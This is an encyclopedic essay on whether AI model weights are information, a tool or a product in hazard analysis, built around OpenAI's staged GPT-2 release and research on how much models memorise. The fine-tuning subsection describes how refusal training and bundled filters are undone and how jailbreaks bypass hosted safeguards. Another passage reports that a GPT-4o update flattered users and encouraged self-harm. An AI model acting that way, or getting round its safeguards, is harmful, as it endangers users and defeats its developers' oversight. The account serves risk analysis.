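# Model weights as information, capability or product in hazard analysis

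## What model weights are and what a hazard analysis asks

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the fixed set of calculations that uses them, together make up the working model. A developer can keep the weights file on its own servers or put it on the internet. If anyone can download the weights, the model is an open-weight model, even if the developer publishes nothing else. Since OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, people have argued over whether some models are too dangerous to publish in this way. They disagree partly about whether a weights file is knowledge that someone might misuse, a tool that does work, or a product that someone supplies.

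### From training to a running model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, does a little arithmetic and passes the result on. A weight sets how strongly one incoming number counts. Take a toy spam filter with a single unit and two inputs. The first input is the number of exclamation marks in an email. The second is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book and 0 if not. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −3. For an email with four exclamation marks from a known sender, the unit computes

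4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−3) = −1.

The filter treats any total above zero as spam, so this email gets through.

If the email was spam after all, the total should have been +1, so the unit was off by 2. A standard training rule multiplies that error by each input and by a small step size (say 0.05), then adds the result to the matching weight. The first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from −3 to −2.9. The same email now scores 4 × 0.9 − 2.9 = 0.7, and the filter catches it. Training changed only two numbers in the program, and nobody wrote a rule about exclamation marks.

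Large models are trained by the same kind of correction, repeated on an enormous scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, chosen datasets and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

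The developer ends up with a file that can be copied. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the chip maker AMD (2026) described the file's contents in a guide to running the model. The file holds about 2.78 trillion numbers in 497,220 separate blocks and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive.

Using a trained model is called inference. The computer takes an input, works through the layers with the stored weights, and produces an output. The weights file does nothing without software that implements the architecture and chips with enough memory. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each fragment of text, but different fragments need different parts, so all the weights have to stay loaded. AMD spread them over eight data-centre processors, where they took up about 191 of the 288 gibibytes of memory on each.

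That hardware is expensive, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is available and one that a given person can use. It puts the cost of the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, at a minimum of $256,000, excluding servers. Users can reduce the cost by renting machines by the hour or by storing the weights at lower precision, which takes less memory. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, and the paper mentions one such offshoot of DeepSeek's work that runs on a personal computer. The number of people who can use a released model in practice therefore depends a good deal on its size.

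### What a developer can publish

"Releasing a model" can mean several different things, because a developer can publish each part of its work without the others.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Research paper | Learn the method; repeating it still takes code, data and computing power |
| Training code | Run the same training procedure, given data and chips |
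| Training data | Study what the model learned from, or train another model on it |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the finished model without repeating the training |
| Hosted access | Send requests and get answers while the file stays on the provider's servers |

The last two rows matter most for what follows. With hosted access, people use the model through a website or a programming interface, and the provider sees the requests and can refuse them. People who have the weights can use the model unobserved and without anyone's permission. Bengio and colleagues arrange the possibilities as a range, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to releases of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. Between these, in order, are hosted applications, programming interfaces, interfaces that also let customers adapt the model, and downloadable weights.

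Most models that people call "open source" are released without all of their code and data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the label overstates how transparent these releases are, since nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without the code and data. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but according to NVIDIA's listing of the model, Moonshot has not disclosed the pre-training datasets or how it collected them. A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered as a hosted service in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication the next day.

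### Fine-tuning, safeguards and the lack of an undo button

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It uses the same correction process as the spam-filter example but starts from weights that already work, so it needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that the big companies neglect. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

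The same procedure can remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and rules for closing accounts. These work only where the provider runs the model. A developer can ship a filter with open weights, but a user who holds the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

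Other safeguards are built into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This training is fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. It also reports that researchers broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make undoing them onerous.

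Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be the most durable option, since fine-tuning then has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite a tenfold advantage over defences that developers add after training. Casper and colleagues found that filtering worked well for whole areas of science, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can help where the harmful skill is nearly the same as the useful one, as in attacking and defending computer systems. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. A user can still give a filtered model a dangerous document and ask for help with it.

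Users also find ways around the safeguards on hosted models. Some use wordings that get past refusals, known as jailbreaks, and some have stripped safeguards through the fine-tuning services that providers sell. But a provider that notices a problem can act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published the same year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published corrected weights, but it could not have made anyone use them.

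A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publishing them is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most open-weight models appear, can delete a file, which stops some casual users but doesn't remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, notes that the French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. The agency adds that takedown requests work better for very large models, because people tend to run those in commercial data centres. A closed model's weights could also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

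### The questions of a hazard analysis

Engineers carry out a hazard analysis before a decision, to work out how something could cause harm and what might prevent it. Applied to a weights file, it comes down to five questions:

1. What exactly is the hazardous thing?
2. How does harm follow from it?
3. Who could cause that harm?
4. What could those people do without it?
5. Which controls exist, and which of them still work after publication?

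The hazard is hard to identify because others can modify the model that a developer publishes. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend assessing the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. Testing only the version that refuses harmful requests would not measure this.

An analyst traces the steps that could lead to harm. To attack a hospital's computers, for example, someone has to obtain the model, get past its refusals, find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, and get in unnoticed. The analyst looks for the step that most limits attackers, since a model that helps only with the easy steps changes little. Harm can also occur without an attacker, for instance when many companies build on one open model and inherit the same flaw.

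Tse and colleagues sort the people who could do it into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. The groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

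Answering the fourth question requires comparing a release with search engines, textbooks, hired experts and the models already in circulation. The risk it adds beyond these is its marginal risk. As NTIA observes, researchers mostly study models that are already out, which gives limited guidance about the marginal risk of the next one.

Controls can act before publication, as data filtering does, or outside the model, as when DNA synthesis companies screen orders. A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, a form of structured access, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

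### Three framings

All five questions apply to any weights file, but people begin from different ones, depending on what they take the file to be.

In the **information framing**, weights are knowledge whose spread may enable harm, much as a published recipe lets anyone who reads it make the dish. An analyst using this framing asks what the weights reveal, who doesn't already know it, and whether those people would find it elsewhere.

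In the **capability framing**, the analyst treats weights as a dual-use tool, one with both beneficial and harmful uses, and judges them by what the model can do when someone runs it. A lathe is similar, since it can cut a chair leg or a gun part for an owner who could make neither by hand. The analyst starts with the model's abilities and the skill and hardware its user needs.

In the **product framing**, weights are something one party supplies to others, like a drug. The manufacturer has to test the drug, warn about side effects and answer for defects, even though patients decide for themselves whether to take it. The main questions are what the supplier owed the people affected and whether a safer design was possible.

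The three framings can overlap. When Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, it kept some information out of the model, tried to reduce the model's hacking ability and made a design choice about a product it was going to supply. An analyst could accept all three descriptions and still have to decide whether to check first what information the model contains, what it can do, or what Moonshot owed the people the model might affect.

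## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for a page or more and often stay coherent. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not publish that version because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It was concerned about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam.

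Researchers in the field normally published their trained models, and the decision to release GPT-2 in stages set off an argument that lasted the rest of the year. Many participants alternated between treating the weights as information and treating them as a tool.

### What OpenAI published and what it held back

In February OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text with a trained model, and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the three larger sets of weights. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who would initially reproduce it and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but set no date for releasing anything more.

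| Month in 2019 | Size of the model published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Paper and text-generation code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

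OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters and later restated them. The name "staged release" dates from May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treats the staged release as a change of stance. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the nine months as staged from the start. The February announcement supports the magazine's version, since it mentions no later stages.

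In the meantime, OpenAI gave four academic partners access to the larger models under contract. The partners had to report on their work every four weeks and hand over any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

Each release also depended on what other people could already do. In May OpenAI judged that many groups could train a model similar to the 355-million-parameter version. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from.

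### The evidence for full release

OpenAI released the full model in November along with several findings, and said that one of them, from a survey on credibility, had made it more inclined to release the model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch took the opening sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and OpenAI generated 300 continuations of it with each of the three larger models. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, but nobody selected the best stories. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to run from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

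The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, so the survey did not clearly show that the full model would fool more readers than the 774-million-parameter model OpenAI had released in August. But Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents, and 19 readers gave the full model's stories perfect marks, compared with 14 for the smaller model. Someone running a disinformation campaign could generate many stories and keep only the best, so a model's best stories may matter more than its average ones. The survey also covered only one news topic, and it measured whether readers found a story credible, not whether it changed their minds.

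The baseline is also a problem. OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published three months earlier. That is the right comparison for the marginal risk of the last step, but a developer who compares each step only with the previous one can add a lot of risk in total through increases that each look small. The score rose by 0.19 in the last step and by 0.84 from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one.

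OpenAI trained a classifier that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. For example, suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

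The 95% figure also came from fairly favourable conditions. Accuracy passed 90% only for texts of about 70 words or more, and it depended on the settings that control how the model picks each word. A detector trained on text made with one setting sometimes did no better than chance on text made with another.

Researchers on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute tested what someone could do with GPT-2's weights. They fine-tuned the model on four collections of texts: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They then generated about 50 passages from each of the four resulting models, starting with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Keyword counts and topic clustering showed that the passages mostly reflected the ideology of their source texts. In a small test,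 fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. If anything, these findings counted against release, but they did not show that any extremist group had the skill or the wish to do the same, or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

OpenAI also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had watched websites and anonymous forums where people spread disinformation or organise hate campaigns. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing code to do so, and the people talking seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of monitoring mostly catches amateurs. A government or a professional criminal group could have been using the smaller models without OpenAI knowing. The company had also not yet published the full model, so there was little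 misuse of it to observe.

None of this showed that GPT-2 was harmless. The case for publishing rested more on the small step from the previous release to the final one, the benign uses people had found (such as code completion and grammar correction), and the likelihood that determined people would build the model anyway.

### The analogy with computer security

OpenAI called its February decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) trace the phrase to computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily tell its maker first, allow time for a fix, and then tell everyone. The hazard in that case is information about the flaw, and secrecy is useful for about as long as it takes to write a patch.

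The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that responsible disclosure hardly fitted GPT-2. OpenAI had no software maker to warn and nobody was writing a patch, since the weakness lay in people's readiness to believe what they read. OpenAI had also set no date for publication, although responsible disclosure is meant to end with the information being published. EFF thought waiting would only raise the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while the public stayed ignorant of it.

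Others also drew on computer security but came to different conclusions. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was undecided about release but saw a use for a delay. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) did not want AI researchers to surprise the public with the equivalent of a "zero-day", an attack on a flaw that nobody has had time to fix.

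Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued for openness by analogy with computer security. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he had at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a language model in full, he acknowledged the dangers but said that researchers needed access to these tools to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the analogy holds. A software company can send a patch to all its users within weeks, but nobody can change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice or a well-written article that quickly.

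The language of disclosure probably seemed natural because of how AI researchers shared their work. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, explains that researchers publish a trained model as part of reporting an experiment, so that others can check that it performs as described. They therefore release models as "scientific knowledge objects rather than hazardous machines".

OpenAI's actions in February 2019 fit the capability framing better than its wording does. If the hazard had been the knowledge of how to build GPT-2, OpenAI would have needed to withhold the paper, but it published it. It withheld the finished model, along with the code and data that would have made it cheaper to build another.

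### What it took to build another GPT-2

Nearly everyone agreed that somebody else could replicate GPT-2. How much that mattered depended on the cost, which Howard estimated the day after the announcement. OpenAI's previous model, GPT, had taken one month to train on eight processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed it would take 80 processors a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to roughly $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

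In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had never worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing time at about $50,000 and reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that an overwhelming number of interested parties could train such a model, so OpenAI's delay was not keeping the model from anyone whose access was a concern.

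That claim goes further than the evidence, because Google donated the computing time and the students adapted code that another team had published with a model called Grover. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a version of GPT-2. In an addendum to his account, he admitted that it was not an exact copy, because OpenAI had not published some of the details he needed. He had also made beginner's mistakes in measuring its performance, such as letting test data mix with training data. Leahy had meant to publish his weights but changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

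When a discovery is a fact, others' ability to replicate it is a good reason to publish. If a locksmith notices that a paper clip opens a common brand of padlock, and any burglar could discover this in an afternoon, keeping quiet protects hardly anyone. Replicating a costly training run, however, takes $50,000 and the skill to spend it well, which a government has and most small-time spammers lack. Withholding the weights could therefore stop the spammers for a while, though not the government. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise expect published weights to be most useful to people who cannot afford the training.

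How much that matters depends on who would misuse the model. Howard's main fear was a foreign power trying to swing an election, and a foreign power can easily afford $100,000. Even Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), conceded that some of those with the most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own.

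The cost of replicating a model also stops being a barrier once someone publishes a replica, because anyone can then download it. The Brown students showed that OpenAI's barrier was low, and by publishing their weights they removed it for everyone, including spammers. A developer who withholds a model therefore relies on every other capable developer to do the same.

### Publishing the model as a defence

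Several critics held that releasing GPT-2 would make people safer. Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, made a version of this argument in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as atom bombs and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, but people who know how easy it is to fake a photograph are harder to fool with one. Zhang wanted governments to restrict dangerous destructive technologies and everyone to publicise deceptive ones. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

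Zelikman replied that text is a harder case than photographs. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they lose more if they have to distrust the words. He was especially worried about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. During the dispute over US net neutrality rules, fake comments in favour of repeal had been recognisable because they followed almost identical templates. With GPT-2, someone could easily vary the wording of every comment, and readers who knew that such comments existed would still not know which ones were real. OpenAI's later detection results partly supported his concern, since short texts were the hardest to classify. Zelikman suggested remedies such as verifying every user's identity or listening only to people one already trusts, but thought each would spoil something that people value about the internet.

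Zhang's argument relies on knowledge for protection, and a paper with a public demonstration would spread much of that knowledge without the weights. To justify publishing the weights as well, he added that few people outside the field read research blogs, while websites and artworks made with open models reach a large audience. Zelikman's argument was about a tool and what it makes easier to do.

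KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) takes the tool argument further. It sets aside whether GPT-2 could produce unlimited human-quality text on a chosen theme, and argues that an open model with that ability could do harm. That may be right about some later model, but it supports withholding GPT-2 only if GPT-2 already had the ability or if developers needed practice at withholding models.

*Why We Released Grover* (2019), written for The Gradient by Rowan Zellers of the Grover team, made a more practical version of the defensive argument. Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, generated fake news articles for researchers to study and could also detect them. It told its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy, and it flagged GPT-2's with 96% accuracy without training on them. Zellers thought a serious adversary would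 not bother with Grover's weights, because the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train and such an adversary could afford a bigger model. The team published its code and smaller models, gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it, and opened it to everyone some months later.

This argument for release treats the model as a capability that both attackers and defenders can use, but that helps defenders more. OpenAI's experiments only partly supported it. The company built its best detector from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and this detector outperformed one built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. Defenders may therefore need a large amount of GPT-2's output more than its weights, and OpenAI had already published samples of that output in May. They would still want the weights to study fine-tuned versions, whose output seems harder to detect,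 judging by the Middlebury test.

Hugging Face was more cautious in 2019. It released a demo chatbot based on GPT-2, with an explanation of what chatbots cannot do, and decided not to publish the large model.

### Who should answer for a release

Hardly anyone in 2019 described GPT-2 as a product, but some of the complaints make most sense as complaints about one. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists while refusing it to academics, and had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It also doubted that any organisation could assess its own work objectively. Zellers had a similar worry about his own team, which had checked every applicant for the largest Grover model under rules it had made up itself. Zelikman, though he supported withholding, wanted companies to be legally accountable when they negligently release a harmful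 model.

OpenAI took on some of the duties of a supplier. It published a "model card" that described GPT-2's biases and gave recommendations for its use. But its contract with research partners gave no warranty except that OpenAI had the rights to the model, and it strictly limited OpenAI's liability while leaving the partner's unlimited.

### GPT-2 in hindsight

The narrow question of whether to withhold GPT-2 no longer matters. In May 2024, software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest version from scratch for $20, as Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. The full version would cost more, but anyone can now download far stronger models, such as Kimi K3, which has roughly 1,850 times as many weights as the full GPT-2.

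Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic. In an essay that Willison excerpts in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared the staged release to a trade in which an investor is right about what will happen but wrong about when. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, though Willison notes that he still wanted governments to monitor the technology.

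OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that its caution over GPT-2 had been "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). Miles Brundage, who had helped run the staged release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the new account leaned towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

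The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence for or against the staged release. It does not make the precaution unreasonable, because OpenAI did not know in February 2019 what others would do with the model. It also does not show that the delay prevented anything, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything immediately.

Staged release survived in a looser form. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had told MIT Technology Review that it achieved little for a model as easy to copy as GPT-2 but might set a useful precedent. The blog post *Staged release* objects that the term has since become vaguer. For GPT-2 it meant publishing the weights of smaller models before larger ones. OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, through hosted access, and other developers began to offer hosted access before publishing weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its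 image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

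## Weights as hazardous information

Many people in the debate over GPT-2 assumed that some knowledge is dangerous to spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already catalogued the ways this can happen in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A simple case is a burglar learning where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. Three details in Bostrom's text make a weights file a harder case.

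### Bostrom's definition and a file of numbers

Bostrom's study of information hazards covers only harm from true information. A single weight, such as the 0.9 in a spam filter, is neither true nor false, but a whole file of weights could count as true information in two ways. It may contain facts, such as the boiling point of a solvent, that people can extract by asking the model questions. Or it may work like a blueprint, which is accurate if the thing someone builds from it does what the designer intended. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 for fake news and impersonation, which work by deception and have little to do with facts in the file. GPT-2 could therefore be an information hazard only as a blueprint for a machine that writes deceptive text.

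Bostrom also sets aside, in a footnote, utterances that do harm by acting as commands. A dictator who orders an invasion spreads information, but the soldiers don't learn a dangerous fact from it. They obey. The footnote is about people, but a similar distinction matters for computers. A blueprint does nothing until an engineer has understood it, whereas someone can run a weights file without understanding any number in it. If the harm comes from a computer's executing the file and nobody has to learn anything, the file is more like the order than the blueprint. (Toby Shevlane, whose thesis covered the GPT-2 episode, treats software as information and tool at once.)

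The third detail is that Bostrom has a separate category, "artificial intelligence hazard", for threats that come mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication. He keeps it out of "information system hazards" because a human brain is also, in a sense, an information system, and a category covering every risk from intelligence would be too mixed to be useful. Risks from AI can still enter his scheme as "development hazards", in which progress in a field of knowledge gives people new abilities with bad consequences. His main example is the basic physics that led to the atomic bomb. On this account, a paper describing a better way to train hacking models could be an information hazard, but storing a particular model's hacking skill in a file does not by itself make that skill one.

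Several of Bostrom's narrower categories might still apply. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence. A weights file is a data hazard if it retains such data and someone can extract it, which is an empirical question.

An idea hazard requires much less detail, because sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others to work on it. The GPT-2 announcement and paper had already created that hazard, so withholding the largest weights did not reduce it.

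An attention hazard arises when somebody points to a potent idea that is already public. Bostrom explains that a person who wants to do harm has so many methods to search through that anything that narrows the search helps. A model could narrow it by picking the few useful documents out of many useless ones, even if all of them were already on the open web. Conspicuous secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a developer who announces that a model is too dangerous to publish tells attackers what to look for.

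Model weights probably fit best under what Bostrom calls an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as intended and serves a harmful purpose. He imagines a government database about citizens that is safe with the government that builds it but very useful to a worse one that inherits it. A downloaded model that helps an attacker is similar. However, the database is dangerous because it answers queries, and the natural remedy is to control who can query it. An analyst who puts weights in this category is therefore mostly asking what the system does, rather than what secrets the file contains.

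### The argument for withholding

Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to suppress it. Bostrom offers a catalogue and makes no attempt to weigh the harms against the benefits of knowledge. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. An argument for withholding weights on the ground that they are hazardous information needs at least four premises:

1. The weights hold facts that would help someone to cause serious harm.
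2. Would-be attackers lack these facts and cannot get them elsewhere.
3. The attackers could apply the facts if they had them.
4. Withholding the weights keeps the facts from them.

If all four are true, withholding prevents some harm, and the developer can then weigh that against the benefits of release.

The argument works well for some secrets. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. A tenant with a key could presumably use this information, and most tenants would not have thought of it themselves. The flaw was also hard to fix, because owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, which was a reasonable charge given these premises.

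The premises also have to be true of the same people. Suppose amateurs lack a fact but could not use it, while a government laboratory could use it but has known it for years. Withholding the fact would then prevent no harm, even though each premise is true of someone.

### How much a model memorises

Whether weights hold facts depends partly on how much they can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models built like GPT-2 can store about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which takes 11 bits to specify, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

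A model that has memorised a string can predict it, so a compression program using the model's predictions needs fewer bits to record the string. If a string takes 204 bits with the model's help instead of 704, the model holds 500 bits about that string. Random strings have no grammar or subject matter to learn, so any saving must come from memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large sets of random strings and added up the savings until the total stopped rising. For one model with 6.86 million weights, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 per weight. Across 16 model shapes at ordinary training precision, the number of bits per weight ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

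For the full GPT-2 the sum is

1.5 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 5.4 billion bits = 675 megabytes.

GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, about 59 times as much as the model could hold. Ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well. But even at a quarter of its size, the training text would take up 10 gigabytes, still about 15 times what GPT-2 could hold, so the model cannot be a copy of its training data.

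The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is uncertain. The models trained on random strings had at most about 20 million weights, so applying it to GPT-2 assumes it holds for a model 75 times larger. Morris and colleagues also describe it as a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store information. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels that gave 0.78 bits per weight for its own models, which would give GPT-2 a capacity of about 147 megabytes.

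The number of times a model sees each fact also affects how much it stores. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier experiments in which models stored 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but 1 bit after 100. They argue that most researchers have trained too briefly and tuned too little to find the limit. In their own experiments, they trained one-layer models on invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that got every fact right. The width needed (the number of values the model uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, from 45 facts to 49,920.

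Basareh and colleagues conclude that large models may hold substantially more information than earlier estimates suggest. They may be right, but their fits concern the model's width, and they separately count the table that gives each name its own row of numbers, which grows with the number of facts. Whatever the training method, a file cannot hold more information than its own length, and GPT-2 stored at 32 bits per weight is 6 gigabytes. So the estimates of capacity differ widely, but none is large enough to hold the whole training set.

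Even a model as small as GPT-2 could hold dangerous information. Ebola's genome is about 19,000 letters long. With four possible letters, each takes 2 bits, so the whole sequence would fit into less than 5 kilobytes. The hazard depends on which part of the training text a model keeps.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorised passages from 200 books. They were interested in copyright, but their method would work for any document. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This is a strict threshold, because a model has to give each correct token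 a probability of about 87%, on average, to reach it. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but the amount varied widely between books. With the threshold raised to one in a hundred, extractable passages covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, supplying a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. It produced nearly the entire book, with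 a similarity of 0.992 to the original on a scale where 1 means identical.

Some weights hold long, exact passages of training text, and a low average rate of memorisation is weak evidence about any particular document. A developer who wants to know whether a model has memorised a dangerous protocol has to test for that protocol.

The books that models memorise most tend to be popular, and one model had memorised famous quotations even though its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Text that many websites repeat seems the most likely to be memorised. This complicates the argument for withholding weights, because the facts that a model stores most reliably are often the ones that an attacker could most easily find without it. Cooper and colleagues similarly observe that there are easier ways to pirate a book than to extract it from a model.

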